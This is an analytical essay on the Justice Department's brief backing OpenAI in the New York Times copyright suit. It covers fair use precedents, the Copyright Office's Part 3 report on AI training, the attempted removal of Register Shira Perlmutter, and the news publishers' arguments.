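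This description favors OpenAI, because no one owns vocabulary or syntax and copyright does not protect facts. It is also fair to say that a model learns by predicting the exact words a reporter chose, in the order the reporter chose them, and copyright protects that choice and arrangement. Judge Chhabria, who ruled for Meta, wrote that LLMs "are trained on the creative expression in copyrighted books". The Department quotes that remark only to criticize the market-harm argument he based on it.

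The Department then argues that OpenAI and the Times use the article for purposes that differ "in kind". OpenAI copies it "to build an intelligent, interactive model", while the Times published it to inform or entertain readers. In support, the Department quotes both California judges, citing Alsup's word "spectacularly" and Chhabria's phrase "highly transformative". It relies on Chhabria for the first factor, although its argument on the fourth is mainly against his reasoning.

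Much depends on how broadly one describes OpenAI's purpose. Building a general language tool has little in common with the purpose of a story about hospital bills, but building a product that answers questions about the news, among other things, is closer to it. The Third Circuit later found Ross Intelligence's purpose highly similar to Westlaw's. However, Ross's product was much narrower than ChatGPT and competed with Westlaw in a single business, so an LLM's generality helps OpenAI on this point.

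#### Google v. Oracle

The Department calls the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle* "instructive". Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, to build its Android phone software. The copied lines, called declaring code, organize and name the tasks that programmers can call on. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks, but it copied the declaring code exactly so that programmers who knew Java could write phone software without learning new commands.

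The Court held that Google's copying was fair use, in part because it helped programmers create new things. The Department reasons that if exact copying for that purpose was transformative, copying an article to teach a model the relationships between words must be too. Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* interprets the brief to mean that the government considers AI training an even stronger case for fair use than Google's.

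Training probably has a stronger claim to fair use than Google's copying in one respect. Google put Oracle's code into a product that it distributed to the public, whereas a training copy stays on the developer's servers. But the Supreme Court also relied heavily on the kind of work Google copied. It placed declaring code further from the core of copyright than most computer programs, because the code is functional and its value comes largely from programmers having learned it. The Times's articles are very different from such code, and Martin's novels are even more so. The Department does not mention this part of the Court's reasoning.

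#### Authors Guild v. Google

*Authors Guild v. Google* is probably more useful to OpenAI, because it binds Judge Stein and involved ordinary books. Google had scanned millions of whole books without permission. Users could search for a phrase and see which books contained it, with a few lines of text around each match. The Second Circuit held that Google could copy a whole book to build a search tool that revealed little of it. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the Department draws from the two Google cases the principle that copying can be fair when it makes a new technological function possible, even if the copier reproduces entire works in the process.

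Training fits that principle well, but ChatGPT gives users something different from what Google's search gave them. Google's search told people about the books, and someone who found a promising snippet might buy one. ChatGPT's answer about the hospital chain's billing contains information from the article, and a reader may be satisfied with that. The Department can reply that the information consists of facts, which the Times does not own, and the Second Circuit said that losing a sale to someone who only wanted a fact generally does not count under copyright law.

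The judges in that decision also stressed that Google had designed its snippets so that nobody could read a book through them. The Department therefore concedes that an LLM's output may not be transformative if the model "reconstructs and disseminates" an original work. Under the Department's premise, this concession does not weaken OpenAI's case on training.

### Commercial purpose, the other factors and remedies

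The Department of Justice devotes one short paragraph to OpenAI's commercial motive, which it says "does not move the needle." It gives two reasons, both from *Campbell*. First, most of the activities that section 107 lists as examples of fair use, such as news reporting and criticism, are usually commercial. Second, the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial character matters. The second reason helps OpenAI only if the Department is right that training is transformative, so the paragraph adds little independent support.

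The Department discusses the second and third factors in a single footnote, on the ground that they rarely play a major role. It quotes the Second Circuit's remark that a transformative purpose also affects the second factor, the nature of the work, and concludes that this factor likely favors OpenAI. It does not distinguish news reports from novels, even though it has said that its arguments apply to book authors.

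On the amount used, the Department admits that developers copy entire works. It again relies on *Authors Guild*, where the judges cared less about how much Google had copied than about how much it made accessible to the public as a competing substitute. The Department says that training makes nothing accessible to the public, and that only "a very small fraction" of a model's answers would reveal protected text.

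Another footnote discusses remedies if OpenAI loses on some of its outputs. The Department cites *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges not to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Department concludes that a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" could not justify a remedy that cuts off LLM outputs in general or threatens massive liability for them, let alone for training.

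This could matter a great deal to OpenAI because the Times, in its original 2023 complaint, asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets that contained its work. Under the Department's approach, if Judge Stein found only that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces articles, he could order OpenAI to prevent that but could not make it discard the model.

The footnote's argument is weaker for damages, because *CASA* concerned injunctions and the Department cites nothing that would limit damages. The Copyright Act lets a plaintiff choose statutory damages, up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, without proving what the infringement cost. Complete Music Update notes that AI companies that lose these suits might owe billions or even trillions of dollars.

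The Department supports the footnote with a slide that OpenAI's lawyers filed in June 2025, in which the company said it had taken steps to prevent substantial reproduction. The Department offers no independent evidence that the sliver is tiny. OpenAI's later count of verbatim reproductions in its chat logs would support that description if the court accepts the count and OpenAI's counting method.

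### What the Department left open

The brief does not discuss piracy. The Department describes collecting works as one of three stages in building a model, but never says whether the way a developer got a copy affects the fairness of training on it. Sterne Kessler describes this as sidestepping the question.

The Department's method of judging each use separately may be unhelpful to OpenAI on the question of pirated books. Under that method, downloading a book from a pirate site and keeping it in a library would need its own justification. Judge Alsup reasoned in roughly this way about Anthropic's pirated library. OpenAI would presumably prefer the approach of Judge Chhabria, who gave little weight to the source of Meta's books, but the Department's method fits better with Alsup's.

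The Department of Justice also leaves open whether any particular output infringes. It says judges can assess outputs case by case, asking whether the text is substantially similar to the original and could replace it. The department does not discuss retrieval-augmented generation, in which ChatGPT fetches a current article to write its answer. Its closest remark is that publishers can sell developers access to real-time and paywalled content whether or not training is fair use.

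The Justice Department begins the brief's last paragraph by conceding that the fair use inquiry "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue ..." Earlier, it quotes the Supreme Court's warning against bright-line rules and a 1976 House report that said much the same. These statements are hard to reconcile with the bright-line rule the department requests at the end of its section on the government's interest, where it asks the court to reject "any argument that training LLMs on copyrighted texts violates copyright law."

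One can reconcile them by reading the brief narrowly. In the sentence after the concession, the Department opposes only "broad copyright liability that would generally render" unlicensed training unlawful. Elsewhere it uses qualifiers such as "without more" and "in and of itself". On this reading, training is ordinarily fair use, but an unusual developer could still lose. The Department does not describe such a developer. It wrote the brief before the parties filed their summary judgment motions, and took its account of the technology from the Times's allegations and an earlier opinion by Judge Stein. It had therefore not tested its position against the evidence the parties submitted that week.

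### The quotation from the Framework

On the third page, the Department cites the Framework for the president's position. It accurately summarizes three of the White House's recommendations on creators, including that a licensing law should not address whether licenses are required. It then quotes only part of the sentence on training.

| The Framework's sentence, in order | What the brief does with it |
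|---|---|
| "Although the Administration believes that" | Leaves it out |
| "training of AI models on copyrighted material" | Quotes it, then adds "in and of itself" |
| "does not violate copyright laws" | Quotes it |
| "it acknowledges arguments to the contrary exist" | Leaves it out |
| "and therefore supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue" | Leaves it out |

In the Framework, the White House presents the words in the second and third rows as a belief and immediately qualifies them. The brief states them flatly as law, with an added phrase that narrows the claim slightly by confining it to training. It does not mention that the president's advisers had acknowledged an opposing view.

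The Department offered the Framework as evidence of what the administration thinks, but its quotation leaves out part of that view. Lawyers may quote only the part of a document that helps them, and the missing words are not a precedent that the Department had a duty to disclose. It also linked to the whole Framework. Woodward's public comments were just as unqualified. NOTUS's *'Darn Unusual' DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* quotes his post on X attributing the opposing view to "a plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law".

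The Department was also selective about executive orders, citing those of January 2025 and June 2026 but not the December 2025 order, the only one of the three that mentions copyright.

### Letting the courts decide

The filing can easily be reconciled with the Framework's policy of leaving the question to the courts, because Judge Stein will still decide and the White House had asked only Congress to hold back. The White House had also stated its view of the law in the same sentence as that request, so the administration was clearly not neutral. Complete Music Update notes that officials generally said courts should answer the question and that the brief shows which answer they want, but it does not describe the two positions as contradictory.

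The case against the brief rests on the White House's reason for wanting judges to decide the matter, which was that there were arguments on both sides. An administration that takes that view might be expected to let the parties make those arguments, or at least to tell the judge that it considers the question open. The Department instead sided with OpenAI and warned of damage to national security if the company lost. Brandon Butler, who directs Re:Create, a coalition of libraries and public interest groups that favors fair use, told NOTUS that the government was doing more than offering a legal opinion. "They're saying, 'We have a stake in this case,'" he said.

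The Framework's text better supports the first answer, but the second is right that the tone changed. In March, the White House cited deference to the courts as a reason for restraint, but by September the government was arguing its view in court.

The Department thinks judges should not adopt the market dilution theory, and its brief says that whether AI warrants "a wholesale rewriting of copyright principles" is a question for "the People and their elected representatives". But the White House had told Congress to take no action that would affect the courts' resolution of fair use. A publisher who followed the brief and went to Congress for a remedy would find that the administration had asked Congress to wait. The two positions are compatible only if Congress acts after the courts have finished.

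### How outside readers judged the argument

Most of the outside specialists who assessed the brief agreed with its main conclusion, though several had argued for it long before the government did. The copyright lawyer Jonathan Band told NOTUS that the Department had taken "very mainstream positions", similar to views legal scholars had held for decades. He considered the brief serious and well thought out.

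Sag places the Department's argument in a line of cases about what he calls non-expressive use. Search engines, plagiarism detectors and people who take software apart to see how it works all copy whole works as an intermediate step, and courts have repeatedly found this fair when the copier does not ordinarily pass the original expression on to the public. The Department never uses Sag's term, but he says its argument matches the theory he has been writing about since 2009. His agreement shows that the argument has a scholarly basis, but he already had a position on the question.

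He accepts that training and output are distinct acts but finds the Department "a little bit too categorical" about separating them. He imagines training an LLM only on the Harry Potter novels and releasing a system that reliably produces new stories closely reproducing J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. It would be artificial, he argues, to say that those stories are no evidence of why he copied the books. In his view, a developer whose model infringed in large volumes during ordinary operation could not defend the training as transformative.

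Sag would analyze the two uses separately but consider the developer's conduct at the output stage when judging training. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would object, because a model that mostly reconstructs its training data would be "a catastrophically expensive photocopier". OpenAI could well win under his version too, but Judge Stein would first have to look at how often ChatGPT regurgitates text and what OpenAI did to prevent it. The Department would have him decide the training question without that evidence. Sag's version is more persuasive because it keeps the rule from *Warhol* and avoids an absurd result in the Harry Potter case.

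Sag also thinks the Department could have explained better why licensing is impractical. He says that deals covering millions of works are sometimes possible but that licensing will not scale to billions. He would be surprised if a court cited the Department's warnings about national security and competition as a reason for its reading of section 107, though he thinks a judge might take them into account without saying so.

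Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt and a longtime advocate of broad fair use, agrees more with the Department's legal position but criticizes its lawyers much more harshly. In his Techdirt article *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, he says that AI training "absolutely is fair use" and that a contrary ruling would endanger search engines, book scanning and computer analysis of large text collections for research. He praises the Department for stating that fair use is not infringement at all. But he finds the national security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary, because the fair use analysis stands without it.

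Judges normally presume that government officials act properly and in good faith. Masnick thinks the Department lost the benefit of that presumption under Pam Bondi and then Todd Blanche by repeatedly filing bad briefs in other cases, so a judge may now discount a good one.

That should matter less for the legal argument than for the rest of the brief. Judge Stein can read *Authors Guild* himself and decide whether the Department described it correctly, but to assess its predictions about American competitiveness, he would have to rely partly on the government's word.

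Joe Patrice, a legal journalist, shares Masnick's distrust but thinks less of the drafting. "The brief is bad, though it stumbles toward the correct legal conclusion," he writes in *DOJ Tells Court AI Training Is Fair Use*. He accepts that conclusion only if the developer acquired the works legally and the model does not reproduce their exact text. The Department does not address the first condition, which the book authors say OpenAI failed to meet, and treats the second as irrelevant to training.

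## The Copyright Office's report on AI training and the attempt to remove its head

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a 108-page study by the U.S. Copyright Office known as the Part 3 report, concludes that some training on copyrighted works will be fair use and some will not. Patrice's two conditions, lawful acquisition and no reproduction of exact text, both matter in its analysis. The Office released the report nearly sixteen months before the Justice Department filed its brief. The day after the release, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter. A court order has kept her in office while she challenges the dismissal.

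### How the Office made the report

The Copyright Act requires the Register to conduct studies and advise Congress on copyright. In August 2023, the Office published a notice of inquiry, a formal request for public comment, on how developers collect and use works, how fair use applies to those practices, and what licensing arrangements exist or might develop. The Office received more than 10,000 comments, the overwhelming majority of which addressed at least one of those subjects.

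Some of the commenters are now on opposite sides of the New York case. The Times complained of "creating output that is substitutive of our content", while OpenAI said its models need to learn from as broad a range of examples as possible. On most issues, the Office summarized each side's comments and then gave its own view, which usually fell between them.

The Office had experience with fair use. Every three years, it has to assess whether certain proposed exemptions from the law against breaking digital locks are likely to involve fair use. It also helps form the government's position in major fair use cases, and it cites the government's briefs in *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle*, which both supported the copyright owner.

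But the Office acknowledged that it could consider only publicly available information. It couldn't settle factual disputes such as how easily users can get a model to reproduce what it has memorized. Judge Stein will have evidence on that question from OpenAI's logs. The Office also wrote before the two California rulings of June 2025, so of the three main decisions on AI training, it could draw only on the Delaware ruling against Ross Intelligence.

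The Office released the report on May 9, 2025, as a "pre-publication version". Its notice, reproduced in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Prepublication Version of Report* (Price, 2025), attributes the early release to inquiries from Congress. In the cover note, the Office also mentions interest from stakeholders and promises a final version "in the near future". It expected no substantive changes to the analysis or conclusions, so it was presenting its settled view rather than seeking comments on a draft. The law firm Manatt, in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, calls this form highly unusual and notes that the Office had not used it for Parts 1 and 2, which dealt with digital replicas and whether AI output can be copyrighted.

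More than a year later, the Copyright Office had still not published the final version. After a Supreme Court order of June 30, 2026, Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* suggested that the Office might now publish it, since Perlmutter was staying. In September, the Justice Department was still citing the May 2025 version.

### When training involves copying

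Fair use matters only when copying would otherwise infringe, so the U.S. Copyright Office began by looking for copies at each stage.

At the acquisition stage, developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into smaller collections. Each step makes copies, and deleting them later does not undo the copying. Most commenters agreed or did not dispute this.

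Training makes more copies, as the developer first puts the dataset on faster storage and then feeds it to the model in batches, which creates temporary copies of the works or large parts of them. Whether the temporary copies matter legally depends on how long they last. The Second Circuit held that pieces of a television program, kept in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds, were too fleeting to count as copies. This question may matter little, because the developer has already made longer-lasting copies.

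Commenters disagreed more about whether the finished model is itself a copy. The answer depends on what the model retains in its weights, the internal values that training adjusts. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that one image model takes up 4 gigabytes, while the images used to train it take up around 80,000 gigabytes. No compression method could fit all of those images into the model.

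The Office replied, in effect, that a model can contain some of its training data without containing all of it. When researchers gave an image model the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a nearly identical version of a portrait from its training data. Since the prompt contained only a name, the Office reasoned that the picture must exist in some form in the weights. It compared the weights to the JPEG format, which also stores a picture as numbers. The Office found a "strong argument" that copying the weights of such a model also copies the works it has memorized. If a model has not retained substantial protected expression from a work, copying its weights does not infringe the copyright in that work.

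This matters most for companies that let the public download their models, because a person who copies the weights could infringe copyright without having trained a model. Users had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month. OpenAI mostly keeps its models on servers it controls. In its brief, the Justice Department did not address whether a model can contain copies of the works used to train it.

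In RAG, a system looks up documents to answer a question. The Office found that this also reproduces the documents, whether the developer stores them in a database in advance or the system fetches them from a website or search engine when the user asks.

### A scale of uses

On the first fair use factor, the Office began with the same sentence from *Warhol* that the Justice Department later quoted, and agreed that different uses of a work need separate consideration. But it added that compiling a dataset or training on it is "rarely the ultimate purpose", so a judge must also consider what the developer is training the model to do.

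Second Circuit decisions supported the Office on this point. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the court considered both the scanning of the books and the search tool that Google built from the scans. In a 2016 case about the radio company Sirius XM, the same court said that the fair use analysis of an internal database of recordings was "bound up with" whether the company's ultimate use of the copies was permissible. The Justice Department did not mention the Sirius XM case in its brief.

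Because developers train models for many purposes, the Office placed their uses on a scale. Its examples follow, roughly from most to least transformative.

- Training a model for research, or for a closed system that cannot replace the original works. A model trained on books, articles and social media posts might only help a website moderate what its users post.
- Training a general model on a large and diverse dataset, which "will often be transformative". The Office contrasted copies of Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep* with a model that can translate emails and correct grammar.
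- Training a model on one kind of work to make more of it for the same audience, such as a music model that generates new recordings. This is "at best, modestly transformative". Using the same model to remove distortion from recordings would be more so.
- Training an image model further on pictures from a popular animated series so that it can generate the series' characters. The Office found it hard to see this as transformative at all.

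The scale works for Sag's hypothetical model trained only on the Harry Potter novels, which would belong near the bottom. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which people use for almost everything on the list. Developers also train general models before knowing all the ways people will use them, so they might not know at the time whether the training was lawful. The Office recognized that one model can serve both kinds of purpose, and suggested considering whether the developer restricts the model's output.

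The Office rejected two arguments that training is always transformative. One was the theory of non-expressive use, which Sag and two other law professors had put forward in their comments. The Office called it "mistaken" because language models learn how writers select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it considered "the essence of linguistic expression". The professors and the Office mostly agree about what happens during training, but disagree about whether it should matter under copyright law when the author's expression never reaches the public.

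The other argument was that a model learns as a person does. The Office noted that people aren't allowed to copy every book in a library just because they want to learn from the books. It added that people have imperfect memories of what they read, whereas a developer makes perfect copies and produces a system that can write at superhuman speed. Two months later, Trump made the same comparison to a human reader in his speech on the AI action plan.

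The Office viewed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) less favorably than general training. Developers train on a huge collection to make a model better at many tasks, while a RAG system fetches a particular article to answer a user's question. The Office thought this was less likely to be transformative when the system summarizes or abridges the article, and it specifically mentioned news. It considered linking to the article less of a problem.

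### Pirated works and safeguards

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use "without being determinative". Later, Judge Alsup took piracy more seriously than the Office had, and Judge Chhabria gave it little weight.

The Supreme Court doubts whether a copier's bad faith matters to fair use, which is the main difficulty for the Office's position. In *Google v. Oracle* the Court wrote that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved". The Office answered that these doubts arose in cases where someone had used a work after the owner refused permission. It argued that taking a work from a pirate site goes further, because owners have a right to control access to their works, even against someone who plans to make fair use of them. The Office also counted the piracy under the fourth factor, since a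 developer that downloads a pirated collection has not paid for access to the books.

Safeguards against copied output affect several parts of the Office's analysis. Developers can block prompts that ask for protected text, train the model to refuse them, give it hidden instructions not to reproduce such text, or filter its answers before the user sees them. If these measures work, the model is less able to serve the purpose of the original works, and the training may be more transformative. Users are also less likely to read the output in place of the original.

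They matter most under the third factor, the amount used. The Office thought copying whole works was less clearly justified for AI than for Google's book search, because Google had to copy a whole book to make its full text searchable, while no single book is necessary to train an LLM. But it accepted that developers may need enormous numbers of whole works to reach current levels of performance. It decided that the factor might not weigh against a developer with a transformative purpose if little or none of the copied text reached the public.

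Google had set a high standard for such protection. It showed at most three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently blocked one page in ten. It turned snippets off entirely for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted. The Office wrote that no AI safeguard is infallible, but it did not say how many failures would be too many. It left disputes over how well particular safeguards worked to the courts, where Meta had argued that nobody could get more than 1 percent of any book out of Llama, and music publishers said that users could easily evade Anthropic's safeguards.

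### Market harm and advice on licensing

Under the fourth factor, the Office counted sales lost when a model reproduces a work or when a RAG answer satisfies a reader who would otherwise have paid for the article. It also endorsed the market dilution theory, while acknowledging that this was "uncharted territory".

Lost license fees can count as well, though this reasoning risks being circular. An owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use, but if that use is fair, no fee was due. The Second Circuit addressed this problem in a 1995 case about photocopying journal articles for researchers at the oil company Texaco by counting only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed."

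Applying that test, the Office found that some industries were already licensing their work. The Associated Press had announced a deal in July 2023 that let OpenAI train on part of its archive, and Condé Nast, which publishes *The New Yorker*, had signed with OpenAI in August 2024. The Office thought licensing most practical for national news outlets, record companies and others with large catalogs and clear ownership. It was much less sure about online reviews, personal blogs and social media posts, whose writers may be impossible to find. It concluded that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed use where developers can buy the licenses they need, but may favor the developer where no workable market can develop, because there is then no market to harm.

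The Office saw strong claims of public benefit on both sides and did not think they changed the balance. It acknowledged that licensing is easier for companies with more money, but said that competition problems belong to antitrust law and do not alter fair use. The Justice Department later argued, as part of its case for OpenAI, that licensing would favor the richest AI companies.

The Office declined to give a formula for weighing the four factors. It expected noncommercial research to be fair use if the output does not reproduce the works. It considered fair use unlikely if a developer copied expressive works from pirate sources to produce competing content without restrictions, even though licenses were reasonably available. It wrote that many uses "will fall somewhere in between".

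The Office advised the government to let voluntary licensing develop without intervening yet. It opposed a compulsory license, under which the law would let developers use works at a set rate without the owners' permission, because such rates are hard to change once an industry depends on them. If licensing failed for a particular type of work, it recommended considering extended collective licensing, in which an authorized body licenses a whole sector but individual owners can make their own deals instead. It also thought requiring owners to opt out of training conflicted with the basic principle that copying needs consent.

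Some of this resembles what the White House recommended ten months later. The Office encouraged the Justice Department to issue guidance on antitrust law and collective licensing, including on the benefit of an antitrust exemption. The White House asked Congress in the Framework to consider such an exemption. Neither wanted Congress to rewrite fair use for now. But the Office expected some developers to need licenses, whereas the White House believed training was lawful without them.

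The Office admitted that the licensing market was hard to interpret. Some developers may have bought licenses only to avoid legal uncertainty, and others may have refused because they were relying on fair use. The existing deals therefore show that some publishers can license their work, but not what developers would pay if the law were clear.

### A news model under the report and the brief

Suppose a company trains a general chatbot, without permission, on millions of news articles, including the Times's hospital investigation, and sells subscriptions to the chatbot. Filters almost always stop it from reproducing the articles. The U.S. Copyright Office and the Department of Justice would approach the case as follows.

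| Question | Copyright Office | Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training transformative? | Often, but less so if the chatbot serves the same purpose as the articles | Yes, whatever the chatbot later produces |
| Does copying whole articles count against the company? | Less, if the filters work | Probably not, because training shows nothing to the public |
| Do lost license fees count as market harm? | Yes, if a licensing market exists or is likely to develop | No discussion under the fourth factor |
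| What if the company went around a paywall? | This weighs against fair use | No discussion |
| What if the chatbot summarizes an article it has just fetched? | This is a separate use, and less likely to be transformative | No discussion |

The company wins on training under the brief, but the case could go either way under the Part 3 report. The company would have a good argument on the first fair use factor and some help from the second, since news articles are factual. The Times would have a good argument on the fourth, because the Office thought national news outlets could sell licenses for training.

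Now suppose the filters fail and the chatbot regularly prints several paragraphs of the investigation. Under the Office's approach, the training becomes less transformative, the third factor weighs more heavily against the company, and the Times can point to lost sales. Under the Department's approach, the Times could sue over those answers, but they wouldn't change the analysis of training.

The Office and the Department still agree on much. Both regard training a general model as transformative in many cases, although the Department goes further. Both accept that an answer that reproduces an article may infringe even if the training was fair use. Both cite *Authors Guild v. Google* for the point that a lost sale doesn't count against fair use if the reader only wanted a fact. The Department also concedes that fair use depends on the facts of each case, which is the Office's main conclusion.

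The Department said Perlmutter "ignored all the caselaw emphasizing the required use-by-use analysis". That is wrong about the report as a whole, since the Office quoted *Warhol* on this point and cited *Authors Guild* and several other cases in support. The Department was criticizing the few pages on market dilution, where the Office does not return to those cases. It would have been fairer to say that the Office drew a different conclusion from them.

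The Department leaves a bigger gap on license fees. It discusses licensing as a matter of national interest but does not address the *Texaco* test in its argument on market harm. Judge Stein will have to apply that precedent or explain why it does not help the publishers.

### The dismissals

The Librarian of Congress appoints and oversees the Register. President Obama appointed Carla Hayden as Librarian in 2016, and Hayden appointed Perlmutter in 2020. The following dates come from the government's account in *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (Sauer, 2025), Solicitor General D. John Sauer's request to the Supreme Court.

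On May 8, 2025, Trump dismissed Hayden. The Copyright Office released the Part 3 report the next day, and on May 10 Trump directed Perlmutter's removal. He had chosen Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche appointed another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, as acting Register. The government contends that Perkins's appointment was enough to remove Perlmutter.

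Perlmutter sued to get her job back. Both sides agreed that a president may dismiss the Librarian at will and that a Librarian may dismiss the Register at will, because Congress has not restricted either power. They disagreed about whether Blanche was lawfully acting as Librarian. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction*, a statement from her lawyers, says he was not and so could not dismiss her.

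Trump had relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president temporarily fill certain vacant posts in executive agencies. Perlmutter argues that the Act does not cover the Library of Congress because the Library belongs to the legislative branch. If Perlmutter is right, Trump could dismiss Hayden but could not use the Act to replace her with Blanche.

Sauer argues that what the Library's officials do matters more than its name and history. The Register issues regulations, decides applications to register copyrights and takes part in talks with foreign governments, all of which he considers executive work. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had itself called the Library "undoubtedly" part of the executive branch in a 2012 case. Sauer adds that Perlmutter's argument would undermine her own appointment, because the Constitution allows only certain officials,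 such as heads of executive departments, to appoint an officer like the Register.

Those arguments are substantial, but they fit some parts of the Register's job better than others. The Part 3 report came out of her duty to advise Congress, which looks much more like legislative work than deciding registrations does. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which supports Perlmutter, describes in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* a brief it filed in September 2026 for Democratic members of Congress Joseph Morelle and Jamie Raskin, who argue that Congress created the Register as a legislative officer under the Librarian's control.

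### Perlmutter v. Blanche in the courts

Perlmutter lost at first in the trial court, which refused to reinstate her temporarily because it found that she had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later victory could not repair. The court explained its reasoning most fully in a ruling on July 30, 2025.

On September 10, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ordered officials not to interfere with Perlmutter's work while she appealed. Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, thought Perlmutter was likely to win and compared the dismissal to a president "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports that the majority faulted the trial court for overlooking a "genuinely extraordinary situation". Judge Justin Walker dissented, reasoning that the Librarian and Register exercise executive power.

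The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the matter on October 1, and Sauer then asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order. On November 26, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blanche v. Perlmutter*, the justices put off a decision until they had heard two other cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the Federal Trade Commission, and *Trump v. Cook* concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the government's request immediately.

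The Supreme Court refused the request on June 30, 2026, in an unsigned, two-sentence order. Perlmutter stayed in office, but Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) notes that the order left open whether Trump can remove officials from within the Library.

Reid (2026) reports in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* that by July 2 the trial judge had asked both sides for more briefing on their summary judgment requests. In the autumn, the administration urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter during her appeal. It argued that the Supreme Court's decision temporarily protecting Cook did not entitle Perlmutter to the same treatment, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

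In the brief supporting OpenAI, the Department of Justice described Perlmutter as "currently challenging her removal". It did not tell Judge Stein that she was still doing the job, or that the Supreme Court had refused two months earlier to suspend the order protecting her.

### The motive for the dismissal

Perlmutter alleges that Trump removed her because he disagreed with the Part 3 report. In his account of the facts, Sauer records the allegation without confirming or denying it. The Constitutional Accountability Center says the administration was "seemingly punishing" her for the report, which is an inference from the timing.

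Trump ordered the removal of the Office's head the day after it published a long report that the AI industry had reason to dislike, which suggests that the two events were connected. By July, he and David Sacks had publicly taken the industry's side on training. That fits Perlmutter's account, although they did so after the dismissal.

But Trump dismissed Hayden the day before the report came out. Unless officials already knew what was in it, the report cannot explain her dismissal, and Trump might have wanted to replace the Register along with the Librarian regardless of the report. Perlmutter may have hurried the report out because Trump had just dismissed her superior, which would help explain its unusual form. That is also an inference, and the Office gave a different reason.

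The lawsuit may never settle why Trump wanted the Register removed. Both sides accept that a lawful Librarian could dismiss her without giving a reason, so the judges may need to decide only whether Blanche held that power.

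## The publishers' case against a ruling on training alone

The news publishers want Judge Stein to consider everything OpenAI and Microsoft did with their articles. On September 4, 2026, their lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, signed a 92-page brief asking the judge to hold the companies liable for copying at each stage: acquiring the articles, training on them, "grounding" answers in them (also called RAG) and reproducing them in the answers. PPC Land notes that redactions hide a fifth category of copying. Kint (2026), the head of Digital Content Next, infers in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* that the hidden category concerns copies the two companies passed to each other.

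In their motion, the publishers press their grounding and output claims only against Microsoft for now, because they have asked the court to sanction OpenAI over evidence and consider the same claims against OpenAI premature until the court rules on that request. Like the government, they are therefore willing for the court to decide on OpenAI's training before its output. But they want the judge to consider what OpenAI built with the articles when he decides whether the training was fair.

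The publishers seek judgment on only some of the 10.8 million articles. The Times and the Daily News papers limit their request to articles for which at least 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A jury would decide the rest. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts connect only 6.3 million of the articles to training. The publishers want statutory damages for each article rather than for each issue of a newspaper. At the statutory minimum of $750, 6.3 million articles would come to about $4.7 billion. OpenAI disputes counting by article, and also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles.

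### Answering the same readers

Like the government, the publishers start from *Warhol*, but they rely on a different part of it. According to Kint, they remind Judge Stein that the Supreme Court described substitution as copyright's "bête noire". The Court also said that when a commercial use shares the original's purpose, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has another justification.

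The publishers say the companies share their purpose and have no such justification. *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), from PayAuthors, a website that tracks these suits, summarizes the 76-page opposition the publishers filed on October 23. They argue that training on articles and grounding answers in them both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. Someone who wants to know why the hospital chain's bills are so high can read the Times's investigation or ask a chatbot. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question".

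On justification, they say the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalize, meaning to handle tasks and text that were not in their training data. This is probably their best answer to the government's emphasis on how many things an LLM can do. If OpenAI could have built a general tool without the Times, the tool's generality does not explain why the company copied the Times. But the argument may be too broad. A developer could probably do without any one source in its training data, though not without all of them, so every rights holder could make the same argument.

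The publishers also try to show that OpenAI wanted high-quality writing in particular. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the company gathered a broad range of web text without targeting news. According to Kint, the publishers respond that the scraper for WebText, an early OpenAI dataset, favored pages that people had curated. They add that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, under a license limited to noncommercial linguistic education, research and technology development. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it did not fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further) on that corpus, which does not address other kinds of training or other models.

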